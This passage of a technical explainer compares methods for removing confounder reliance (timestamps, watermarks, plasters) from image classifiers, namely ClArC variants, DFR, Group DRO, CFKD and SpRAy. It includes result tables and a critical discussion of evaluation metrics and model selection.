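Using a filter as the CAV can do even more harm in RR-ClArC, whose penalty is zero when the gradient is at right angles to the CAV. With the filter, the gradient then lies along $(1, 1)$, so the penalty pushes the network towards using the sum of the two neurons, which includes the watermark. With the pattern, the gradient has to lie along $(0, 1)$, so the network ignores the first neuron.

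Filters also depend on the scale of each neuron's values. Suppose a watermark changes two neurons' activations by $(1, 1)$, and the filter is also $(1, 1)$. If the first neuron's values were ten times larger, the watermark would change the activations by $(10, 1)$, but the filter would become $(0.1, 1)$, because a larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The two directions would then be 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues prove that this happens with unregularised logistic regression. Rescaling the neurons first helps filters, but pattern-CAVs still did better in their tests.

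Researchers can measure a CAV's accuracy by adding the confounder to an image, recording how the activations change, and computing the cosine similarity between that change and the CAV. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In VGG16, Dreyer and colleagues found that pattern-type CAVs had a similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while filter-type CAVs had less than 0.6.

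Bareeva and colleagues got less consistent results with a stricter measure, which compares the CAV with the change in each image separately. They added a green box to pictures of birds and tested CAVs in a ResNet18 network. When the CAVs came from images generated with and without the box, the similarity was 0.82 for the pattern and 0.10 for the filter. When they came from the ordinary training set, it fell to 0.56 and 0.04. For sticking plasters in photographs of skin lesions, CAVs from ordinary images failed completely in another network, EfficientNet-B0, with similarities of −0.08 for the pattern and 0.08 for the filter. A pattern-CAV is therefore usually the better estimate, but it can still be poor.

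Filters are still better at detecting whether a confounder is present. R-ClArC uses a filter to detect the confounder and a pattern-CAV to remove it.

### Scoring a correction

Papers on ClArC report up to four kinds of measure. The simplest is accuracy on a clean test set, in which no image contains the confounder. A drop in clean accuracy is a sign of collateral damage. But if the damage affects only a few of ImageNet's thousand classes, such as "digital clock", overall accuracy hardly changes.

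To make the poisoned test set, researchers insert the confounder into every image. A network that relies on timestamps to recognise melanoma will then tend to predict melanoma whatever the image shows, so its accuracy will fall. This is the most direct test of the four, but it can miss overcorrection. A network that has learned to treat a timestamp as evidence against melanoma would still do well, because most images in the poisoned set show something else. The inserted object may also hide valid evidence, as the green box sometimes hid a bird's beak. Researchers have to cut natural confounders, such as plasters, out of some photographs and paste them into others, and Pahde and colleagues warn that their automatic method for this makes mistakes.

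A third measure is the share of relevance on the confounder. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes a network's output score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels, producing a heatmap. The share is the relevance inside the confounder's region divided by the total. This measure doesn't work for a confounder such as a change in brightness, which isn't confined to a region. It also depends on the heatmap being faithful, and Anders and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated a model to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions.

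The last measure is the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, which should be close to zero after a successful correction. Because TCAV ignores the size of slopes, a network with large slopes still gets a perfect result if half of them are positive and half are negative.

The direction used for the TCAV score also matters. Dreyer and colleagues measure slopes along the same CAV that RR-ClArC penalised, so the score could look good even if that CAV was wrong. Pahde and colleagues measure slopes along the change in activations when the confounder is added to each image, which is a more independent check.

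### Results on skin lesions and hand radiographs

Pahde and colleagues tested RR-ClArC with filters and patterns on two planted confounders. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. They also brightened 20% of the hand radiographs from one age group in a dataset of 12,611 radiographs for estimating children's bone age, which they divided into five classes. The table gives the highest poisoned accuracy among the four kinds of filter they tried.

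| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, uncorrected | Clean accuracy, pattern | Poisoned accuracy, uncorrected | Poisoned accuracy, best filter | Poisoned accuracy, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, VGG16 | 82% | 80% | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet18 | 84% | 76% | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 87% | 86% | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Bone age, VGG16 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
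| Bone age, ResNet18 | 76% | 75% | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| Bone age, EfficientNet-B0 | 79% | 74% | 46% | 50% | 61% |

Adding timestamps to 1% of melanoma images made VGG16 fail on most poisoned photographs. The timestamp lowered its accuracy by 54 percentage points. Correction with a pattern-CAV recovered 41 of those points and lowered clean accuracy by 2, while the best filter recovered 9. For EfficientNet-B0 on the same task, even the pattern-CAV recovered only 6 of the 32 points lost.

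The pattern did best in five of the six rows. The exception is ResNet18 on bone age, where Pahde and colleagues suspect that other relevant signals correlate with the confounder's direction. The support vector machine filter that reached 70% for VGG16 on poisoned radiographs also lowered accuracy on clean ones from 78% to 69%, whereas the pattern left clean accuracy unchanged.

The other measures don't always agree with accuracy. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of relevance fell from 62% to 26%, consistent with the large gain in accuracy. In ResNet18, the share fell only from 30% to 28%, although poisoned accuracy rose by 19 points. In EfficientNet-B0, poisoned accuracy rose from 46% to 61%, but the TCAV score for brightness only moved from 0.46 away from neutral to 0.37, still close to the maximum of 0.5. Someone who looked only at relevance in ResNet18, or only at TCAV in EfficientNet-B0,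 would have concluded that the correction had almost no effect.

Gains were much smaller for confounders that occur naturally in ISIC2019. With plasters pasted onto the test images, VGG16's accuracy rose from 75% to 79% with a pattern and to 78% with the better filters. ResNet18 stayed at 79% with every CAV, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 82% to 79% with the pattern. These networks had not relied much on plasters, so there was little to correct. A practitioner may therefore gain less on an ordinary dataset than the large improvements on planted confounders suggest.

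The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also has to be chosen carefully. Pahde and colleagues tried values from $10^5$ to $5 \times 10^9$ and picked the one that worked best on validation images. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on poisoned images rises with $\lambda$ up to a point, after which the penalty harms accuracy in general. Someone with only clean validation images would probably choose too weak a penalty, since ignoring the confounder doesn't improve accuracy on clean images.

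Dreyer and colleagues also compared three of the ClArC methods, all with pattern-type CAVs. Two of their twelve combinations of dataset and network show how much the outcome can vary. In one, VGG16 estimated bone age from radiographs with the brightness confounder. In the other, EfficientNet-B0 classified skin lesions, and the confounder was a barely visible message hidden in the last bits of the pixel values.

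| Method | Bone age, VGG16: clean / poisoned | Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.8% / 49.8% | 84.2% / 62.9% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 19.7% / 29.6% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 77.7% / 72.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest poisoned accuracy, or tied for it, in all twelve combinations. It increased VGG16's training time by about 20%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points in the skin lesion test above, so Dreyer and colleagues' statement that it does not significantly hurt clean accuracy is a little generous.

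P-ClArC nearly matched it on the radiographs without any training of its own, but on the skin lesions it ruined the classifier's performance. The comparison includes only methods that use explanations, so it does not test whether simpler repairs, such as retraining on balanced data, would do as well.

### Collateral damage

P-ClArC can fail this badly because its main assumption is often false. Two concepts are *entangled* when their directions in activation space overlap, so removing one removes part of the other. Bareeva and colleagues looked for entanglement in networks trained on ISIC2019, where bright reflections from a light source tend to occur with one class of benign lesion.

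If a direction represented only reflections, clean images would all have about the same value along it. In ResNet18, their values varied considerably. Some of the highest were for images with pale skin or white patches, which could be relevant to a diagnosis. The CAVs for reflections, plasters and skin-marker marks also overlapped with the average directions of the lesion classes, so projecting out these CAVs would change predictions even for images with no confounder.

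Bareeva and colleagues then corrected three networks for all three confounders. They measured clean accuracy on ordinary test images without the confounders, and poisoned accuracy on test images that each had a reflection pasted on.

| Network | Uncorrected: clean / poisoned | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, by predicted class | R-ClArC, by class and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.3% / 59.5% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
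| VGG16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points, and these figures understate the damage. Bareeva and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine how many of a class's images a network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score on clean images fell from 82.0 to 8.5. A network that gave the same answer for every image and was right 51.5% of the time would also score 8.5, averaged over eight classes. So after P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 seems to predict the most common class for nearly every image.

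The reactive versions mostly avoided this, but they improved accuracy on poisoned images less. In VGG16, P-ClArC raised that accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%. R-ClArC with both conditions raised it only to 27.4%, though it kept clean accuracy almost intact. Its conditions often failed to trigger when a correction was needed. The detector had been right on 93% of held-out examples, but it may have been less reliable on pasted reflections.

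Using only the predicted class to decide when to apply the correction gave better results on poisoned images. A reflection causes errors by pushing the network towards the class associated with it, and predicting that class triggers the correction.

A condition can limit the damage from a bad correction but cannot make the correction work. In another test, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to a third of the training pictures of one artificial bird species and relabelled those pictures as a second species. ResNet18 learned to predict the second species whenever the box was present, and correctly classified only 12.1% of test pictures with the box. P-ClArC raised this to 100%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The network had encoded the box partly along the same direction as real features of the second species, so removing the box made the network mistake real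 members of that species for the first. R-ClArC with a detector corrected 97.0% of the pictures with the box and kept clean accuracy at 97.6%.

With VGG16, by contrast, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on pictures with the box from 27.3% to zero. R-ClArC with both conditions only restored the model's original accuracy, both on these pictures and on clean ones.

### Separating entangled concepts

Entanglement can come from the network, but also from the images used to estimate the CAV. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together in these photographs, and their CAVs point in similar directions.

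They planted a confounder in a VGG16 classifier for blond hair by putting a timestamp on 40% of the "blonde" images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without one, to test whether a CAV for the timestamp would pick up something that merely tends to occur with it.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose half the people in the images are blonde, and each concept adds its own vector to the activation. Then about 99% of images with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 38% of those without. The pattern-CAV is the difference between the two groups' average activations, so it contains the timestamp vector plus about 0.6 of the blond-hair vector and 0.4 of the box vector. Removing the pattern-CAV therefore also removes much of the valid evidence.

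The earlier watermark example avoided this problem because brightness was independent of the watermark, whereas a confounder is by definition associated with the class. One remedy is to compare images within a single class, as Anders and colleagues did in a two-dimensional illustration. Bareeva and colleagues instead pasted confounders onto clean images and compared the altered images with the originals.

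Erogullari and colleagues train the CAVs for all the concepts together and penalise any overlap between them:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\big\| C C^\top - I \big\|_F^2$$

$L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the error of the pattern regression, and each row of $C$ is one CAV, scaled to length 1. The entries of $CC^\top$ are then the cosine similarities between pairs of CAVs. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ removes each vector's similarity of 1 with itself, and the last term adds up the squares of the remaining entries. Two CAVs with a similarity of 0.6 contribute $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$, because each pair appears twice. If $\alpha$ is too large, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer correspond to their concepts. The method can also give chosen pairs more weight.

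Erogullari and colleagues used P-ClArC to correct for the timestamp, once with an ordinary pattern-CAV and once with a disentangled one. The ordinary CAV made the classifier slightly better on images with a timestamp but significantly worse on clean images. With the disentangled CAV, the classifier did well on both. The ordinary CAV's heatmap highlighted the white box as well as the timestamp, while the disentangled CAV's heatmap concentrated on the timestamp.

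This is good evidence that disentangling can reduce collateral damage, but it comes from one network with one planted confounder. The method also needs labels for every concept it separates, so it could not have protected the box without labels for it.

Making CAVs perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they are correct, either. If a network encodes two concepts along overlapping directions, perpendicular vectors misrepresent at least one of them. Erogullari and colleagues check their CAVs by how well they separate images with a concept from images without it, but a filter does this better than a pattern even when it points in the wrong direction for a correction. Comparing the disentangled CAV with the actual change in activations when a timestamp is added would be a stronger check.

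## Do explanation-based corrections beat simpler ones?

The results so far compare ClArC methods with one another and with no correction. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC against two corrections that don't require explanations, Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO. They also included Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses a different kind of explanation.

### The rival methods

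*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, which computes class scores as weighted sums of the features that earlier layers extract. The assumption is that a network which relies on watermarks has also learned to detect smiles, but gives the watermark too much weight. A developer assembles a set with the same number of images from every group, so that the watermark no longer predicts the class, and trains the last layer on it for a few epochs (passes through the data). The smallest group limits the size of the set. If the smallest of four groups has eight images, the set has 32. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced DFR, recommend using images that the network has not trained on.

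*Group DRO* (for "distributionally robust optimization") changes what training minimises. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose two groups each contain 49% of the images and have a loss of 0.1, while two other groups each contain 1% and have a loss of 2. The ordinary average is $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 2 \approx 0.14$, which is low despite the high loss on the two small groups. Group DRO instead tries to reduce the highest group loss, which is 2 here. In practice, it trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses.

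A large network can reduce its training loss on a rare group to zero by memorising the group's few images. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, which makes training put more weight on small groups. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392.

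*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) adds new images to the training data:

1. A generative model makes a small, realistic change to an image that flips the classifier's answer. The result is a *counterfactual*. For a serious face, it could be the same face smiling, or the same serious face with a bolder watermark.
2. A teacher, which can be a human expert or another model, decides whether the true class has changed.
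3. If it hasn't, the classifier was responding to a confounder. The new image joins the training data with its original label. A serious face with a bold watermark, labelled "not smiling", belongs to exactly the group that the data lacks.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

CFKD needs no group labels and works even if a rare group has no examples. It chooses between versions of the corrected classifier by *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class changed. Counterfactuals are explanations because they show what the classifier responds to, but nobody has to name a concept or find its direction.

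### The results

Delzer and Bender used five datasets:

- **Squares** contains artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, and the background's brightness is the confounder.
- **Smiling** consists of the celebrity photographs with faint and bold watermarks.
- **Blond** uses photographs from the same collection. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the confounder is gender.
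- **Camelyon17** contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer. The confounder is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals.
- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The valid evidence is the arrangement of cell layers, and the confounder is the follicle's size.

The first four come in two variants. In the symmetric one, the groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images, as before. In the asymmetric one, they make up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%, so only one group is rare. Each of these eight variants has 800 training and 200 validation images, so each rare group has 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance and has 93 training images in its smallest group.

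For each variant, the researchers trained one ResNet18 from scratch and applied each correction to it. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. Both ClArC methods included further training, so this version of P-ClArC does more than the projection alone, which ruined some classifiers in earlier tests.

Each cell in the table gives AGA / WGA in percent on test images. The last row averages the nine variants.

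| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
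| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
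| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD has the highest AGA on six variants, RR-ClArC on two and DFR on one. This supports Delzer and Bender's conclusion that explanation-based methods generally did better in their setting. But CFKD doesn't use concept vectors, so its results aren't evidence for them. A better test of concept vectors is to compare the ClArC methods with the two explanation-free methods, DFR and Group DRO, which had the same images and labels. RR-ClArC beat both on seven variants by AGA and on six by WGA.

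The size of the advantage varies widely. On symmetric Squares, DFR gained one point of AGA and RR-ClArC gained 28.5. On the two Blond variants, which have the most complex confounder, only CFKD gained more than 2.4 points. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR came first with 81.8%, while RR-ClArC and CFKD did not improve AGA. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed there. The generated tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could say what a correct one would look like.

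The methods also differ in how much time and tuning they need. DFR was the quickest and has almost nothing to tune. P-ClArC took a minute or two per run, but the researchers had to try many settings. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, though no run took more than two hours on these small datasets. CFKD needed the most computation because it has to train a generative model and produce thousands of images.

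### How the choice of metric changes the ranking

CFKD comes second by AGA on symmetric Camelyon17, 2.6 points behind RR-ClArC, but fourth by WGA, almost 23 points behind RR-ClArC. CFKD's four group accuracies add up to $4 \times 78.7 = 314.8$, so the three groups other than the worst average $(314.8 - 45.9)/3 \approx 89.6\%$. The same calculation for RR-ClArC gives 85.5%. CFKD was thus better on average on those three groups but much worse on the remaining one, so a hospital whose patients mostly belong to that group would want RR-ClArC.

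On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO are within a point of each other in average group accuracy (AGA), but Group DRO leads by at least 10 points in worst-group accuracy (WGA). RR-ClArC barely changed AGA there, lowering it by 0.3 points, but it raised WGA from 42.1% to 54.9% while accuracy on other groups fell.

Averaged over all nine variants, P-ClArC beats Group DRO by about four points of average group accuracy (AGA) but trails it by half a point of worst-group accuracy (WGA). Both metrics are reasonable, and the choice between them determines whether the concept-based correction that takes the least compute beats one that uses no explanations.

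Some reversals, however, are too small to mean much. On symmetric Blond, CFKD leads RR-ClArC by 79.1% to 74.5% in AGA but trails by 52.1% to 55.8% in WGA. The rare group in that test set has 165 images, so the WGA figures correspond to 86 and 92 correct answers, and a difference of six images is weak evidence. On Follicles, DFR scores 70.8% and the other four methods all score 66.7%. These scores match 17 and 16 correct answers out of 24, so DFR's lead may rest on a single image. The gap on symmetric Camelyon17 is more reliable because each group has 1,700 test images, but it comes from correcting one network, and a second training run could give a different result.

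The choice of metric also affects the correction. Delzer and Bender selected every model except CFKD's by its AGA on validation images. If they had selected by WGA, they might have kept different models, which would have changed both columns of figures.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

When a rare group has only two validation images, misclassifying one of them lowers AGA by 12.5 points, as much as misclassifying 49 images in a group of 98.

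The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 shows how misleading this can be. It misclassified two of the 200 validation images, and they were the only two images in a rare group. That group scored 0% and the other three scored 100%, so validation AGA was 75%. Test AGA was 55.3%.

The problem gets worse when someone compares many versions of a corrected network. A network that is right on only 30% of the rare group after a poor correction still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If someone tries 20 such corrections and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is $1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 85\%$. A network that is right on 90% of the group after a good correction misses at least one of the two images 19% of the time.

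The errors are not actually independent, because every version starts from the same network, so the risk is lower than this for the same number of attempts. But the real searches involved more attempts. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender varied the layer (13 options), the class used to estimate the CAV (2), the type of CAV (2) and the way of summarising activations (3), giving up to 156 combinations. RR-ClArC has further settings, including the strength of its penalty, and small changes to them could alter its results drastically. DFR and Group DRO have far fewer settings, so there are fewer chances to select a failed correction that scored well by luck.

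On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC had the highest validation AGA when it corrected the first layer, but the highest test AGA when it corrected the sixth. On Follicles, the selected version of P-ClArC used a filter and reached 76.6% on the test set. With a pattern-CAV instead of the filter and no other change, it would have reached 81.1% and moved from last place among the corrections to third. Its rank therefore depends on the validation set used to select the version, as well as on the method.

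Selection was more reliable on Squares, where two images can represent a group fairly well. There, models that did better in validation generally also did better on the test set. For complicated confounders, selection was sometimes hardly better than chance. CFKD avoids this problem because feedback accuracy doesn't depend on two particular photographs, although it does depend on a good teacher.

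### How fair the comparison was

DFR could barely change the network in most of these tests. Its balanced set contained 32 images that the network had already trained on, and in most of the tests the network already classified all of them correctly. The loss therefore started close to zero, and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR raised AGA by 10 points and came second.

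Delzer and Bender did this deliberately, to give every method the same data, and they acknowledge that it probably made DFR less effective. They also seem to have continued from the last layer's existing weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as resetting that layer and retraining it on separate images, and concludes that such methods work mainly because those images are better balanced between groups. The set of 32 was perfectly balanced and still achieved little, so balance evidently isn't enough when the network has memorised the images.

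Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. Researchers normally use it to train a network from the beginning, but here it was used to repair one that already fitted most of its training images.

However, CFKD had help that the other methods lacked. Its teacher was a second network, trained on a version of the data in which all groups were the same size. Delzer and Bender treat this network as a substitute for a human expert, which is reasonable for faces, since a person could presumably recognise a smile whatever the watermark looked like. But they refused DFR extra images as an unfair advantage, while CFKD indirectly benefited from a whole balanced dataset. A human teacher would also have to judge about 4,000 pictures, four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. Labelling the confounder for the other methods means looking at only 1,000, although the expert has to know what the confounder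 is.

The comparison is not independent of CFKD either. Bender created the method, and both researchers worked on an earlier paper about it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, report AGA for the four symmetric variants and Follicles. Their figures for CFKD, P-ClArC and Group DRO are identical to the later ones to the decimal point, and RR-ClArC differs on one dataset, by a single point. Two separate sets of experiments would hardly agree so closely, so the 2026 results are probably not a fresh replication for these methods. Only the DFR results differ substantially:

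| AGA after DFR | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues (2025) | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Delzer and Bender (2026) | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 82.7% |

With the earlier figures, DFR would rank second on Blond, ahead of both concept-vector methods, and would drop from second place to last on Follicles. Largely the same people ran this baseline both times, and the results still differed enough to change its rank, so gaps of a few points elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

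The 2025 paper does contain useful checks on why CFKD works. A teacher that accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier to chance performance, so the teacher's judgement matters. Altering images at random with the same generative model raised AGA on Smiling from 51.3% to 63.1%, but had no effect on Blond, Camelyon17 or Follicles. The quality of the counterfactuals also matters, since CFKD reached 78.7% on Camelyon17 with the preferred method of generating them but stayed at or below the uncorrected 55.3% with three other methods.

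CFKD's advantage also shrank when the starting model was better. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points on Camelyon17 with the ResNet18 trained from scratch. When they trained a simple linear classifier on top of UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images, the lead was 1.6 points (75.2% to 73.6%). Few practitioners today would train an image classifier from scratch on 800 images if a suitable pretrained model existed, so the smaller lead may be closer to what they would see.

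### Evidence from other benchmarks

The explanation-free methods do much better with more data. *SAGE* (2026) reports a WGA of 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for Group DRO on the usual CelebA benchmark, which, like Blond, uses hair colour as the task and gender as the confounder. On Delzer and Bender's two Blond variants, neither method exceeded 43%, and even CFKD reached only 67.9%. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, *SAGE* reports 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for Group DRO. The comparison is loose because the amount of data is not the only difference, but it suggests that DFR and Group DRO did poorly on Blond more because they had too few examples than because of a basic weakness in the methods.

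High scores on these benchmarks don't guarantee success elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined 22 correction methods on eight image and text benchmarks, and seven of the methods came first on at least one. In the published results that prompted their work, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

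They propose that benchmarks disagree partly because a spurious correlation isn't always what makes a task hard. To measure this, they train one network normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, and compare how well each predicts the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{worst group's labels} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

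A high $K$ means that counteracting the correlation helps a lot. CelebA has a $K$ of 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so reweighting made predictions for its worst group less accurate by this measure. On the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues consider valid, methods tend to rank similarly when $K$ is similar. They advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own data and choose a method that did well on a benchmark with a similar value.

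This advice is hard to follow for concept-based corrections. According to Delzer and Bender, the standard benchmark suites include neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD, so there is no large independent comparison of these methods with DFR and Group DRO on plentiful data. With that much data, RR-ClArC might keep its lead, or it might lose it once DFR has a few hundred fresh images per group.

Independent work on corrections that use heatmaps gives some reason for caution. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods guided by explanations and found trade-offs between a model's robustness, its reliance on the confounder and how plausible its explanations look. In a more extreme case, *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) used boxes around the animals to help train classifiers to distinguish pet species in photographs where species and background were correlated.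 The resulting heatmaps concentrated strongly on the animals. But when the backgrounds were removed, accuracy was 50% to 52%, no better than guessing, and swapping backgrounds changed about three quarters of the predictions.

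## Finding a fault that nobody has named

Most of the corrections described so far use labels that mark which images contain the confounder. A developer usually has no such labels, because nobody has noticed that anything is wrong.

*Discovery* means working out which concept a model wrongly relies on, and *repair* means removing that reliance once someone has identified the concept. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the horse tag without repairing the classifier. A test that supplies labels for the confounder measures only repair. In such a test on symmetric Squares, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) received correct labels and still left the classifier almost unchanged.

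Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that repair and discovery require different things of an explanation. For repair, the explanation has to make a claim that could turn out false, such as "removing this direction will remove the error". For discovery, there may be no visible error to remove, so the explanation has to hold up on inputs unlike the ones it came from. In their example, every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, and one neuron leads the model to choose a masculine word in Spanish. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. We can't tell which from the training data, because the two always occur together in it.

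### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A developer could look for confounders by reading heatmaps one at a time, but might have to read a great many, since some images don't contain the confounder and their heatmaps look fine. *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect the groups instead. It has four steps.

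1. **Compute a relevance map for each image.** This is usually done with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or a variant of it. The map can cover the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer. Hidden layers are useful for confounders without a location.
2. **Measure how similar the maps are.** For maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, a common choice is
$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$
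where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\sigma = 1$, two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The analyst can keep only the similarities between near neighbours and set the rest to zero.
3. **Embed the maps.** Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The analyst computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The $i$-th entries of these vectors become the $k$ coordinates of image $i$. If the maps fall into two sets with no similarity between them, two coordinates are enough to put each set at a single point.
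4. **Cluster and inspect.** An algorithm groups the points, or a person draws boundaries around them on a two-dimensional plot. Someone then looks at the images in each cluster and decides whether the network is using valid evidence there or a confounder. Every image in the cluster gets the corresponding label.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros are red and all the other digits are white. SpRAy splits the zeros into two clusters, one that the network recognises by colour and one that it recognises by shape.

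### How good the labels were

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to look for the confounders in their nine dataset variants. The table shows its results on the rare groups, which matter most for a correction. Each rare group except Follicles actually has 10 images across the training and validation data.

| Dataset | Images that SpRAy put in each rare group | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
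| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | no usable labels | |
| Blond, both variants | no usable labels | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 11, in one class only | 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

On Squares, which has the simplest confounder, the labels were nearly perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group of serious faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. Overall accuracy is as misleading for group labels as it is for classifiers. About 96% of SpRAy's labels for that dataset were correct because the two large groups were easy to label, but assuming that every serious face had a faint watermark and every smiling face a bold one would have given 98%.

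The result on Smiling is surprising, since a watermark was the best-known example of what SpRAy can find. Delzer and Bender suggest that the watermark was harder to find here because every photograph had one and only its opacity varied. With 10 images in a rare group, there may also have been too few similar heatmaps to form a cluster.

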